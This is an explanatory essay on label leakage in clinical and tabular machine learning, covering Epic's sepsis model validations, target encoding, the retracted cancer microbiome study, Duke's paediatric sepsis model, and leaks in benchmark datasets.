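The leak in Epic's sepsis model began with the training label. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who evaluated the model. He explained that Epic counted stays that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Hospitals did not bill for sepsis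 that nobody recognised, so the patients an early warning system most needs to find entered the training data as negative cases. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the same kind of order could be a feature and help define the label.

Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, this range was a 95% confidence interval from studies at three sites, with no single estimate. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They replaced Epic's label with one based mainly on clinical criteria and found an AUROC of 0.63. At a threshold of 6, the model alerted on 6,971 stays (18%) but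 missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the alerts, 12% were for patients who had sepsis.

Epic disputed the study. *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports the company's response that the threshold was too low for ordinary ward staff and that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would reduce false alarms, but the choice of threshold cannot explain an AUROC of 0.63, because the AUROC does not depend on any threshold. Epic also argued that the model would probably have identified 183 patients with sepsis whom staff might otherwise have missed, because they had not received timely antibiotics. These patients are the strongest evidence in the study that the model could help, though there were about 38 alerts for each of them.

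Singh did not think Epic's own analysis was wrong, and saw the disagreement as being about when sepsis begins. Later tests elsewhere mostly support the lower figure. In the meta-analysis, which pooled studies covering 922,754 patients, the sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.65, with wide variation between hospitals.

### Scores from before the first order

The 0.63 still included some scores from after doctors had started to act. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) aimed to remove such scores in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. They studied 77,582 adult hospital stays at the University of Michigan between October 2018 and December 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They dated each case to when the patient met one of two official definitions.

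Next, they counted orders for antibiotics, blood cultures, lactate tests and intravenous fluids as signs that clinicians had already recognised the illness. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Lactate was the most common first sign (47.1%), followed by antibiotics (23.7%) and blood cultures (20.0%). Among patients who had these orders, the median time from order to meeting the criteria was 43 minutes for lactate, 46 for cultures and 55 for antibiotics.

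Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score it had reached up to a cut-off, as an alert system would, and compared three cut-offs. The table gives sensitivity and precision at a threshold of 6.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

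A hospital that included every score would conclude that its model was good. The fall from 0.87 to 0.62 comes from removing scores calculated after the outcome, which inflate performance in the same way as features recorded too late. The fall from 0.62 to 0.47 comes from removing scores calculated after clinicians already suspected sepsis. With the strictest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so the alerts were no better than picking patients at random.

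The AUROC depended on which order set the cut-off. It was 0.61 for scores from before intravenous fluids and 0.53 for scores from before blood cultures. It was 0.55 before the first treatment order (antibiotics or fluids) but 0.49 before the first diagnostic order (lactate or cultures). Kamran and colleagues suggest that the model's accuracy rises after doctors order cultures because doctors order them when they strongly suspect sepsis. They add that diagnostic orders also tend to come earlier, which makes prediction harder.

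### Fewer hours and fewer data

The whole comparison is open to doubt because a model could do worse before treatment just from having less information, even if it did not rely on doctors' suspicions at all. The records of patients with sepsis contained a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when the first order appeared, compared with 79 when the patients met the criteria.

In the first of two adjustments, Kamran and colleagues divided the patients with sepsis into five groups by the number of orders in the record when treatment started. In every group, the AUROC was lower for predictions made before treatment than for predictions made before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Patients within a group are more alike, but the later cut-off still gives the model more data on each of them, which could explain the gap. The gap was also smaller in the groups with more orders, as one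 would expect if extra data matter less when the record is already full.

For the other, more informative adjustment, the team built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders.

| Model | Before criteria | Before treatment | Fall in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic Sepsis Model | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.15 |
| Comparison model without orders | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.09 |

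The comparison model never used orders, so losing them can't have affected it. If the shorter record harmed both models equally, it would account for 0.09 of the Epic model's fall, and that model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour would account for the other 0.06.

That estimate could be wrong in either direction. The Epic model may need more data than a model built on vital signs, in which case a shortage of data also explains some of the 0.06. But nursing scores may reflect a nurse's concern, so the comparison model may have lost some leaked information too. Kamran and colleagues attribute the fall to both causes but do not estimate the share of each.

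The way they scored each stay may also have contributed. Suppose that a score contains no information and that each reading is an independent draw from the same distribution. If a patient with sepsis has m readings and another patient has n, the highest of all m + n readings is equally likely to be any of them. The probability that the patient with sepsis ranks higher is therefore:

AUROC of an uninformative score = m / (m + n)

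If each patient is represented by their highest score, and patients with sepsis have four readings while the others have five, random scores give an expected AUROC of 0.44, not 0.5. In the Michigan data, patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while the others stayed for a median of 86 hours. The study appears to have kept the other patients' scores up to discharge, since it describes treatment times only for patients with sepsis. Successive scores for one patient are similar, so this calculation exaggerates the effect, but shortening the window only for patients with sepsis would still lower the AUROC. This may be why the Epic model scored below 0.5, which is otherwise odd for a model that uses vital signs and laboratory results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* criticises the field for relying on one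 kind of evaluation, often one based on each patient's highest score.

If leakage caused the fall, developers should remove the orders and retrain the model, but if a shortage of data caused it, they need better information from the first hours. Either way, this version would have given very little help to a hospital trying to find sepsis before its doctors did.

One result favours the model. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) describe a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital with sepsis fell by 44% after alerts based on the Epic model began. They caution that the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and that greater awareness of sepsis may have led the hospital to record milder cases, which would lower the death rate even if the alerts saved no one.

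### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that replaced the logistic regression with boosted decision trees and let each hospital train the model on its own patients. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, the international consensus definition of sepsis. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents show that the new version relies less on antibiotic orders.

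A model that relies less on these orders may still include them. Dutta and colleagues list the inputs as age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments, drugs given, procedures and previous use of care. They do not specify the drugs, so antibiotics could be among them. The new label also depends on orders. Under Sepsis-3, researchers infer a suspected infection from a culture and repeated doses of antibiotics close together in time, and then require worsening organ function. An antibiotic column would therefore be an input to the rule that defines the label, which is direct encoding.

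Two studies in *JAMA Network Open* tested this version in 2026. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems that had each trained the model locally and put it into use. They calculated one AUROC for scores recorded before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria and another for scores recorded before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order.

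| Health system | Median scores per patient | AUROC before criteria | AUROC before first order |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 93 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 83 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Emory Healthcare | 16 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| MetroHealth | 11 | 0.92 | 0.90 |

The falls of 0.01 to 0.03 are much smaller than the 0.15 that Kamran and colleagues found for the first version. Wong's team also ran the first version in the background on the same patients, and its AUROC before the criteria were met was between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version did better at every site, both before the criteria were met and before the first order. For correctly flagged patients, its median lead over the clinicians' first order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. This is good evidence that the new version depends less on clinicians' actions, because both versions were tested on the same patients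 with the same label.

The absolute figures are harder to interpret. Kamran and colleagues studied only patients admitted to hospital, but the 2026 studies included everyone seen in the emergency department, many of whom went home within hours and are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. In Dutta's data, the AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 for patients admitted from the emergency department. The highest-score method may also have raised the AUROC. The AUROC in the table rises as the number of scores per patient falls, as the formula above would imply if most patients without sepsis had short stays. There are only four sites, and they differ in other ways, so this pattern doesn't establish the cause. But when Wong and colleagues judged each score separately, on whether sepsis followed within four hours, the AUROC was lower, at 0.75 to 0.86.

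Wong and colleagues also had to exclude between 9.8% and 30.1% of the sepsis cases, depending on the site, because Epic advises against using the score in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, precision was between 13% and 26%, so most alerts were false.

Because the model was live, its alerts could also have affected the label. A doctor who responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics supplies two of the Sepsis-3 requirements, so a false alarm could be counted as a correct prediction. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this but consider a large effect unlikely because the sepsis rate did not change and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the first version.

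Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running a silent trial, in which the model scored patients on live data but staff did not see the scores. The trial covered 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the northeastern United States, between March and August 2024. They had trained the model on about 250,000 earlier encounters there. The AUROC for Sepsis-3 was 0.89.

Dutta and colleagues then applied Kamran's test and concluded that performance did not fall significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis, but their results only partly support this. Removing scores recorded after the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic made no difference for Sepsis-3. However, the study dated Sepsis-3 cases to whichever of these came first, so there were almost no scores to remove. The first lactate order is a better cutoff because it is not part of that dating rule.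 When they kept only the scores from before it, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75.

This fall may not be due to leakage either. The AUPRC rose from 0.24 to 0.38 in the same analysis, although a model that has lost information should normally do worse on both measures. The lactate cut-off may have changed which patients were compared. If it removed many patients who never had a lactate test, most of whom were probably not very ill, sepsis would be more common among those who remained and the model would have fewer easy cases to rank. Analysing the same patients before and after the cut-off would show whether this is right.

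Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the new version in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. In a statement to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the company said that most of the studies in the meta-analysis had tested first-generation models. This is a fair objection to applying the pooled 0.65 to the new version, but the figure still describes the model that the other organisations have.

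Neither 2026 study can show whether the new version finds patients whom doctors miss altogether. As Wong and colleagues point out, a label that requires cultures and antibiotics includes only sepsis that clinicians eventually treated. If the model correctly flags a patient whose sepsis nobody ever suspects, the study counts that alert as a false alarm.

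## Label information added by data preparation

Preparing the table can add information about the label that, unlike a billing code or an antibiotic order, does not record any event in the patient's care. A program may replace a clinic's name with the death rate of its patients, rescale measurements group by group, or end a record when the outcome occurs. Filtering by storage time does not prevent this, because every original value may have been stored before the prediction time.

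### Replacing a category with its average outcome

Most algorithms need numbers, but a column such as "referring clinic" contains names, sometimes thousands of them. Giving every clinic its own column of zeros and ones makes the table very wide. A common alternative, target encoding, replaces each name with the average label of the patients who share it. Averages for small clinics are unreliable, so the encoder usually mixes in the overall average p with a weight a:

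encoded value = (positive cases in the category + a × p) / (rows in the category + a)

The count of positive cases includes the row being encoded. Suppose the overall death rate is 0.2, a is 1, and a clinic has referred a single patient. The encoded value is (1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.6 if that patient died and (0 + 0.2)/2 = 0.1 if the patient survived, so any threshold between 0.1 and 0.6 recovers the label. A new patient from a clinic that is not in the training data gets 0.2, whatever their outcome.

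*CatBoost* (Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues, 2017), a description of boosted-tree software, gives an extreme example of the leakage caused by replacing each category with its average label. If every row has its own category and the labels are assigned by coin toss, a tree with one split classifies all the training rows correctly but only half of the new ones. A held-out test reveals this problem if the averages are computed from the training rows alone. If someone encodes the whole table before setting aside the test rows, each test row's encoded value also contains its own label, so the score stays high until the model is in use.

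Leaving each row out of its own average still leaks the label. Suppose all 100 patients come from one clinic and 20 of them died, so the clinic column carries no information. Ignoring the prior, each patient who died gets 19/99, or 0.192, because their own death is left out of the count, while each survivor gets 20/99, or 0.202. A split at 0.197 separates the two groups perfectly.

CatBoost puts the training rows in a random order and computes each value only from earlier rows. The table compares the three methods for five invented patients, again with p = 0.2 and a = 1.

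| Position in random order | Clinic | Died | Average of all rows | Own row left out | Earlier rows only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 2 | M | 0 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 3 | M | 0 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | M | 1 | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 5 | N | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

No value in the last column depends on the patient's own outcome. Values near the top of the order are unstable because few rows precede them, so CatBoost uses several random orders during training. For a new patient from clinic M, it uses all the training rows, which gives 0.44.

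Prokhorenkova and colleagues compared the encodings on eight datasets, keeping the rest of the algorithm fixed. Compared with the ordered method, averaging all rows raised log loss on held-out data by 1.1% to 57%, and leaving out the row's own label raised it by 1.6% to 27%. Computing the averages on separate rows leaks nothing but wastes data, and it raised log loss by 0.9% to 8.3%. On a dataset with only large categories, leaving out the row's own label was worse than averaging all rows (5.5% against 1.1%), because it leaks in large categories as well as small ones.

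Boosting has a milder version of the fault even without categorical features, because each new tree corrects earlier trees that were fitted to the same labels. Prokhorenkova and colleagues found that, in a simple case, the resulting bias is proportional to 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of rows. Their correction mattered most on small datasets. Without it, the error rose by 3.9% on one dataset and 1.1% on another, and changed by less than 1% in either direction on the other seven.

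### A cancer signature in empty columns

When measurements come from several laboratories, researchers usually normalise them, adjusting the values to make them comparable. If the adjustment differs between classes, the model can learn the adjustment.

Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020), in *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, looked for microbial traces in about 18,000 samples from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour sequencing data. They reported distinct microbial signatures in tissue and blood for most major cancers, and proposed a blood test for cancer. Most of their models were 95% to 100% accurate.

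The data came from several sequencing centres with different equipment and methods. To remove these differences, the team used the program voom, which converts counts to logarithms, and then supervised normalisation, which estimates the effect of technical factors such as the centre and subtracts it. The user can also specify a biological difference for the method to preserve. In *PTTM*, which describes another pipeline for tumour microbes, this is the difference between tumour and normal tissue. A model trained to tell the two apart would then receive features computed using the label. Nobody could prepare a new sample in the same way, because its class is unknown.

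Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, found a similar problem in the cancer data, and also found that the raw counts were wrong. For example, the original data attributed an average of 560,000 fragments per bladder sample to *Streptococcus*, but the reanalysis found only 36. Most of the other fragments were human DNA that matched bacterial genomes contaminated with human sequences. This error undermines the biological findings, but it does not by itself give a model information about which cancer a sample came from.

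The normalised values did. *Hepandensovirus*, a virus of shrimps, was absent from the raw data of 17,624 of the 17,625 samples, and the remaining sample had two fragments. After normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland, had the value 3.078874655. Only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A rule that flags samples at or below this value has a true-positive rate of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.004, so its AUROC is

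(1 + 0.90 − 0.004) / 2 ≈ 0.95

The virus was the most heavily weighted feature in one of the models for this cancer, although its raw column was practically empty.

Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, and ran the original team's code on the corresponding normalised values. Across 32 cancer types, the models had a median sensitivity of 0.94 and a median specificity of 0.90. For 14 types, they did at least as well as the published models. Gihawi and colleagues concluded that normalisation had added information about the tumour type to the data, though they did not know exactly where the error arose.

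In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original study, which several of them had worked on. They pointed out that the normalisation program never received the cancer type. They also trained separate models on the raw and the normalised data from each sequencing centre. The AUROCs were equivalent in every centre, and the models relied on similar microbes. This is good evidence that normalisation did not add much signal within a centre. But the raw counts contained human DNA mistaken for bacteria, so a high AUROC on them does not show that the microbes were present. The comparison also leaves out differences between centres, which the original models could use.

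Those differences could have revealed the cancer type indirectly. In *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note that the cancer types were unevenly spread across centres. Ten types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came only from the University of North Carolina, and one other centre supplied just four types. Correcting for the centre can therefore mark certain cancers even if the program never receives the label. This cannot be the full explanation for the shrimp virus, because nine other cancers also came only from North Carolina and very few of their samples can have had such a low value. Some other difference between the groups probably contributed.

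Two members of the defence team later challenged the reasoning about empty columns. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, used a transformation that divides each value by the geometric mean of its own sample and takes the logarithm. Zeros have no logarithm, so a tiny constant, here 10⁻⁶, is added first. In their simulation the median geometric mean was 0.018 in positive samples and 0.0009 in negative ones. A microbe that is absent from every sample then gets these typical values:

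positive samples: ln(0.000001 / 0.018) ≈ −9.8

negative samples: ln(0.000001 / 0.0009) ≈ −6.8

These values agree with the reported medians, and the empty column separated the classes perfectly. But the calculation uses only the patient's own sample, so the value would be available for a new patient and is a legitimate feature. It summarises the rest of the sample and is not evidence about the absent microbe. Austin and Korem reproduced the pattern for three of the four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted, but stressed that this did not validate the original study.

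Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, called their argument a straw man. Salzberg, who had worked on the reanalysis with Gihawi, did not object to the theory but stood by all the findings. Austin and Korem are right that a class-linked value in an empty column does not prove leakage. However, their mechanism does not explain the shrimp virus values well, because 71 tumours with different contents would normally get 71 different values. One value shared by nearly all of them looks more like an adjustment applied to a whole group.

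*Nature* retracted the study on 26 June 2024 with the agreement of all its authors. The retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024), states that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. It does not specify how much of the problem came from normalisation and how much from the wrong counts. Rob Knight, who led the study, accepted the retraction but maintained that the major conclusions were true, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*.

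*Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* lists at least a dozen other studies that had used the table. Its own counts, from 5,734 samples, were often more than 1,000 times lower than the published ones. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin, who had used the table to predict survival and drug response, withdrew their paper after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results. Some associations hold up under stricter methods, such as human papillomavirus in cervical cancer.

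### Records that stop at the event

A leak can also come from how much of each patient's record researchers keep. To train an early warning model, they usually discard everything after the event, when a warning is no longer useful, but the records of patients who never have the event run to discharge.

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *A case study on deep learning label leakage*, describe how label information added during data preparation affected a model at Duke University's hospitals that predicted whether children would develop sepsis within the next six hours. They trained it on 17,491 hospital encounters from November 2016 to December 2020, of which 464 (2.65%) involved sepsis. The model had an AUROC of 0.936 and an AUPRC of 0.440 on the original test data, and 0.937 and 0.405 on 6,545 later encounters, up to June 2022.

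The team then ran a two-month silent trial, in which the model scored patients every 15 minutes. They expected about two alarms a day and got about 30. Almost every patient in the emergency department set off an alarm within an hour of arriving.

Three ordinary steps together caused the leak. First, the team cut the records of children with sepsis at the moment they met the criteria, which shortened their average length from 459.6 hours to 39.6. The other children's records averaged 77.3 hours. Next, to give the network inputs of equal length, the team set every record to 168 hours and filled the missing hours with zeros. Finally, they applied layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean from a set of values and divides by their standard deviation. Records with more zeros had a lower mean, so the normalised values depended on the record's length before padding.

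A simplified calculation shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the network's output is 1 for every real hour and 0 for every filled hour, and that normalisation runs over all 168 hours. For a record with L real hours, the mean is L/168, and each real hour's value becomes:

normalised value = √((168 − L) / L)

| Record | Real hours | Mean before normalisation | Value of a real hour afterwards |
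|---|---|---|---|
| Typical child with sepsis, cut at onset | 40 | 0.24 | 1.8 |
| Typical child without sepsis | 77 | 0.46 | 1.1 |
| Any child one hour after arrival | 1 | 0.006 | 12.9 |

The medical content is the same in all three rows. A model trained on the first two kinds of record learns to associate high values with sepsis, and every new arrival on the ward has a very high value. This matches the alarms in the emergency department.

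Tang and colleagues retrained the model without layer normalisation. On the retrospective data, the AUROC fell to 0.782 and the AUPRC to 0.01. Sepsis occurred in 2.65% of encounters, so an AUPRC of 0.01 would be worse than chance if each encounter counted once, which is inconsistent with an AUROC of 0.782. They probably calculated the AUPRC over individual hours, among which positive cases are much rarer. The AUROC of 0.782 may still be too high, because the septic records still ended at onset.

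Testing on later patients did not reveal the fault because the team had cut and filled the later records in the same way and given the model each record all at once. On the ward, the data arrived hour by hour, and no one could cut a record at onset before onset had happened.

*Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes the general pattern, in which time since admission is a clue to the label because positive records run from admission to the event while negative records cover the whole stay. Events that usually happen near discharge, such as taking a patient off a ventilator, are also clues. They appear in many negative records but are cut out of most positive ones, so a model can learn to treat them as signs that sepsis will not occur. Deleting a length-of-stay column does not remove these clues.

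### Choosing the hours to score

The same mismatch can distort an evaluation even if the model doesn't change. Researchers can reduce it by onset matching, which gives each patient without sepsis an artificial end point. They pair each of these patients at random with a septic patient whose time to onset was no longer than the non-septic patient's stay, then cut both records after the same number of hours.

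*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measured the effect on a neural network trained on MIMIC-IV to predict sepsis six hours ahead. The researchers scored the network in three ways on held-out MIMIC-IV patients and on 40,132 intensive-care stays in Berlin, with and without onset matching.

| Evaluation | Scores that count | Change in AUROC from matching, MIMIC-IV | Change from matching, Berlin |
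|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon | One, six hours before the end point | −0.14 | Little |
| Continuous | Every hourly score before the end point | −0.06 | Little |
| Peak score | The highest before the end point | +0.04 | +0.08 |

Without matching, the fixed-horizon test compares patients who are about to develop sepsis with patients who are about to leave intensive care. Patients about to leave are usually stable, so the model can tell the two groups apart without detecting early sepsis. The peak-score test has the opposite bias because patients without sepsis have longer records. This bias may also have lowered the Epic model's AUROC in the Michigan study.

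The study recommends continuous evaluation without matching, because a ward monitors everyone, including patients who are nearly ready to leave. This makes sense for estimating the model's overall performance, but it is less suitable for testing whether the model recognises early sepsis, since the stable hours before discharge are easy to classify.

Moving the network from MIMIC-IV to Berlin lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.67 under continuous evaluation without matching. The choice of end point changed the AUROC by up to 0.14, nearly as much as the change of hospital. Part of the drop in Berlin may come from the label, because the Berlin data had no culture results and the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics.

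### Patient numbers, row order and blanks

An identifier can reveal where a row came from, even though it should contain no medical information. In KDD Cup 2008, a competition to find breast cancer in X-ray images, Rosset and colleagues found that the patient number helped to predict cancer. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* describes how this can happen when researchers collect mostly positive cases from one source and mostly negative cases from another, then number the patients source by source. A low number may then mean a high risk.

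Suppose a cancer centre supplies 300 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, and a screening programme supplies 1,700, of whom 20 do. The researchers number the first group 1 to 300 and the second 301 to 2,000. The rule "number 300 or below" covers 83% of the cancers and 11% of the other patients, so its AUROC is about 0.86. A random test set contains patients from both ranges, so the rule performs about as well there. But new patients are numbered from 2,001, so a model that uses this rule treats them all as low risk.

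Deleting the number may not be enough, because other columns may contain the same information. If only the cancer centre recorded family history, a blank in that column shows that the patient came from the screening programme. This blank results from how someone combined the files, unlike a blank left because a doctor chose not to order a test, but a model cannot distinguish the two. The Berlin study gave its network an extra column for each of its 52 inputs to show whether the value was missing. The researchers note that these columns may capture useful information about testing but may also encode the habits of a particular hospital.

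Filling in missing values can also add the label. In the table of six patients from the first section, the average lactate is 3.25 among the two who died and 1.90 among the four survivors. If the builder fills missing results with the average for the patient's class, a value of exactly 3.25 identifies a patient who died, much as 3.078874655 identified adrenal cancer. The Berlin study avoided this by using the average of all training patients, whether or not they had sepsis.

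Row order can leak the label for the same reason patient numbers can. One widely used dataset, artificial-characters, describes capital letters as sets of line segments, with one row per segment. Its file starts with the segments of one letter A, followed by those of another A. If software keeps the row number as a column when it reads such a file, that column reveals much of the label. Shuffling the rows does not help if each row keeps its number.

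### Leaks in benchmark tables

Researchers compare new algorithms on collections of public datasets, often without examining each column. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) checked 100 datasets from the main collections and found leaks in 11. Leaks affected 7 of 44 datasets in one collection and 3 of 36 in another. The creators of both collections had selected datasets semi-automatically, by criteria such as size and the performance of simple models.

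*Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (2025) reports overlapping faults. The table gives examples from the two papers.

| Prediction task | What gives the answer away | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Time to multiply two matrices | Three of the four target values are among the inputs | Delete the columns |
| Size of a tip | The total paid, which includes the tip | Delete the column |
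| Which letter a line segment belongs to | The diagonal of the box around the letter, identical for all its segments | Keep each letter's segments together |
| Whether electricity prices rise or fall | Rows from nearby times are in the training set | Split by time |
| Whether a released person is arrested again | Duplicate rows are on both sides of the split | Remove the duplicates |

Only the matrix and tip examples are clear cases of label leakage through features, because their inputs are parts of the answer, as in the sales forecast that used growth in market share. When the matrix data includes the three extra targets, a random forest gives every other feature zero importance. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories* reports that without these targets, the remaining features do no better than a random baseline. The other examples involve train-test contamination, and the diagonal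 is harmful only because a random split puts segments of the same letter in both the training and test sets.

These faults can change which algorithm appears to be best. Some methods, such as TabR, make predictions by looking up similar training rows. Rubachev and colleagues report that such methods can approach 100% accuracy on the electricity data with a random split. They also gain a lot on the re-arrest data, where they can find duplicates. Methods can score well on these datasets by finding a matching row, which is of little use for future cases that have no match in the training data. On eight industrial datasets split by time, Rubachev and colleagues found that simpler neural networks and boosted trees did best. Leaks cannot explain all of that difference, because these datasets are also larger and have many more features.

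*TabSTAR* (2025) warns that when a model is pretrained on many tables, those tables may include the benchmark's rows. Rubachev and colleagues point out that machine learning has no common procedure for withdrawing a faulty dataset, so researchers continue to use tables with leaks that others have already reported.

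## When the same feature is a leak for one use and legitimate for another

A column for the total paid gives away the tip in any model that predicts tips, but whether a clinical column leaks usually depends on how the model is used. Mechanical ventilation leaked the outcome when Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues predicted admission to intensive care, because doctors usually start it after admission. *Predicting 12-month functional outcome in Guillain-Barré syndrome*, a study of a disease in which the immune system attacks the nerves, uses the same column legitimately. Its model helps plan rehabilitation and follow-up and runs at discharge, when staff already know whether the patient needed a ventilator. The developers warn that it is not meant for early prediction at admission.

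Ventilation becomes a legitimate feature if the prediction time is moved to discharge. An antibiotic order that a doctor entered an hour before the prediction is harder to judge, because it already meets the no-time-machine requirement.

### Cadence, perspective and applicability

In *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, Davis, Matheny and colleagues (2023) argue that the common advice to apply a "no time machine rule" lacks the nuance needed to avoid leakage. They ask developers to consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of predictions, and use real clinical models to illustrate both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. Their recommendations are meant to help clinicians and technical staff weigh the tradeoffs in designing, developing and introducing a model.

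Kaufman and colleagues count information as leakage only if the modeller should not legitimately have it, so "appropriate leakage" would be a contradiction under their definition. Davis and colleagues describe label leakage as the contamination of features with outcome information, which may or may not be harmful. One researcher may therefore call an antibiotic column an acceptable leak while another says it is not a leak, and both may recommend the same model.

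Two of the framework's four authors, Balu and Sendak, also worked on the Duke sepsis model whose silent trial exposed a leak. For that model, Tang and colleagues use "prediction cadences" to mean the schedule on which new data reach a model, such as every hour. In plain terms, perspective is whose knowledge the prediction has to improve on, and applicability is which patients the prediction is for, and therefore whether a column has been filled in for them. The framework may define these terms differently.

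### The argument from availability

A developer who wants to keep clinicians' orders in a model can argue as follows.

1. Whatever is in the record at the prediction time is available to the model.
2. Whatever is available to the model is a legitimate feature.
3. A doctor's order is in the record from the moment the doctor enters it.
4. So an order entered before the prediction time is a legitimate feature.

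The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them.

In a live system, the record at prediction time contains only what has been entered by then, but an extract often includes later entries as well. This is less of a problem for orders than for diagnosis codes, because doctors usually enter orders to get something done.

The step from "available" to "legitimate" is the weak one, because it reverses the no-time-machine requirement. In the notation used earlier, the two statements are:

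no-time-machine requirement: legit(y) ⊆ {x : a(x) ≤ t}

the developer's premise: {x : a(x) ≤ t} ⊆ legit(y)

The requirement makes timely availability necessary, not sufficient.

The developer could rescue the premise by choosing the prediction time more strictly. If t must precede the doctor's suspicion, t_s, it also precedes the order, t_o:

t < t_s ≤ t_o = a(order)

The order now fails the no-time-machine requirement, and the argument no longer supports using it. This is hard to apply in practice because hospitals do not record t_s, and a model that runs every 15 minutes produces scores both before and after it. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* therefore recommends that developers specify the stage of care at which the model will be used, as well as the clock time. An order that is visible at query time is valid then, but developers cannot assume that the judgment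 behind it exists at an earlier stage.

The developer can fairly reply that a model that uses orders, unlike one that depends on discharge codes, may be just as accurate in the hospital as in testing, so its AUROC is not false. For this reason, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* keeps the problem separate from temporal leakage. *REFORMS*, by contrast, lists the antibiotic input to Epic's sepsis tool as an example of leakage. Whether to call it leakage matters less than what the developer claims. An AUROC that includes scores from after the order supports the claim that the model ranks patients well during ordinary care, but not the claim that it warns doctors.

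Accuracy that depends on orders is also fragile. Doctors at a hospital with different testing habits will place different orders. If doctors come to trust the alerts and wait for one before ordering antibiotics, the model loses the signal its alerts depended on.

Not all orders reflect suspicion of sepsis. Some hospitals order lactate tests or cultures routinely under a screening protocol. In the Michigan study by Kamran and colleagues, 38.0% of lactate orders for patients with sepsis came from an order set, a ready-made group of orders that a doctor selects together. American quality measures also reward hospitals for treating sepsis early. Orders that staff place routinely may be harmless as inputs, even in an early warning model.

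Deleting the remaining orders does not necessarily solve the problem. A worried doctor may ask a nurse to measure blood pressure every hour instead of every four hours, and the number of readings then reflects the doctor's suspicion. For this reason, *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* warns that removing obvious action features is not enough.

### The case for keeping orders

Orders carry information that the measurements may lack. An experienced doctor notices a patient's colour, breathing and confusion, much of which is never recorded in the table. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues' models of hospital charges showed how well clinicians' actions and basic admission details can predict outcomes without any test results.

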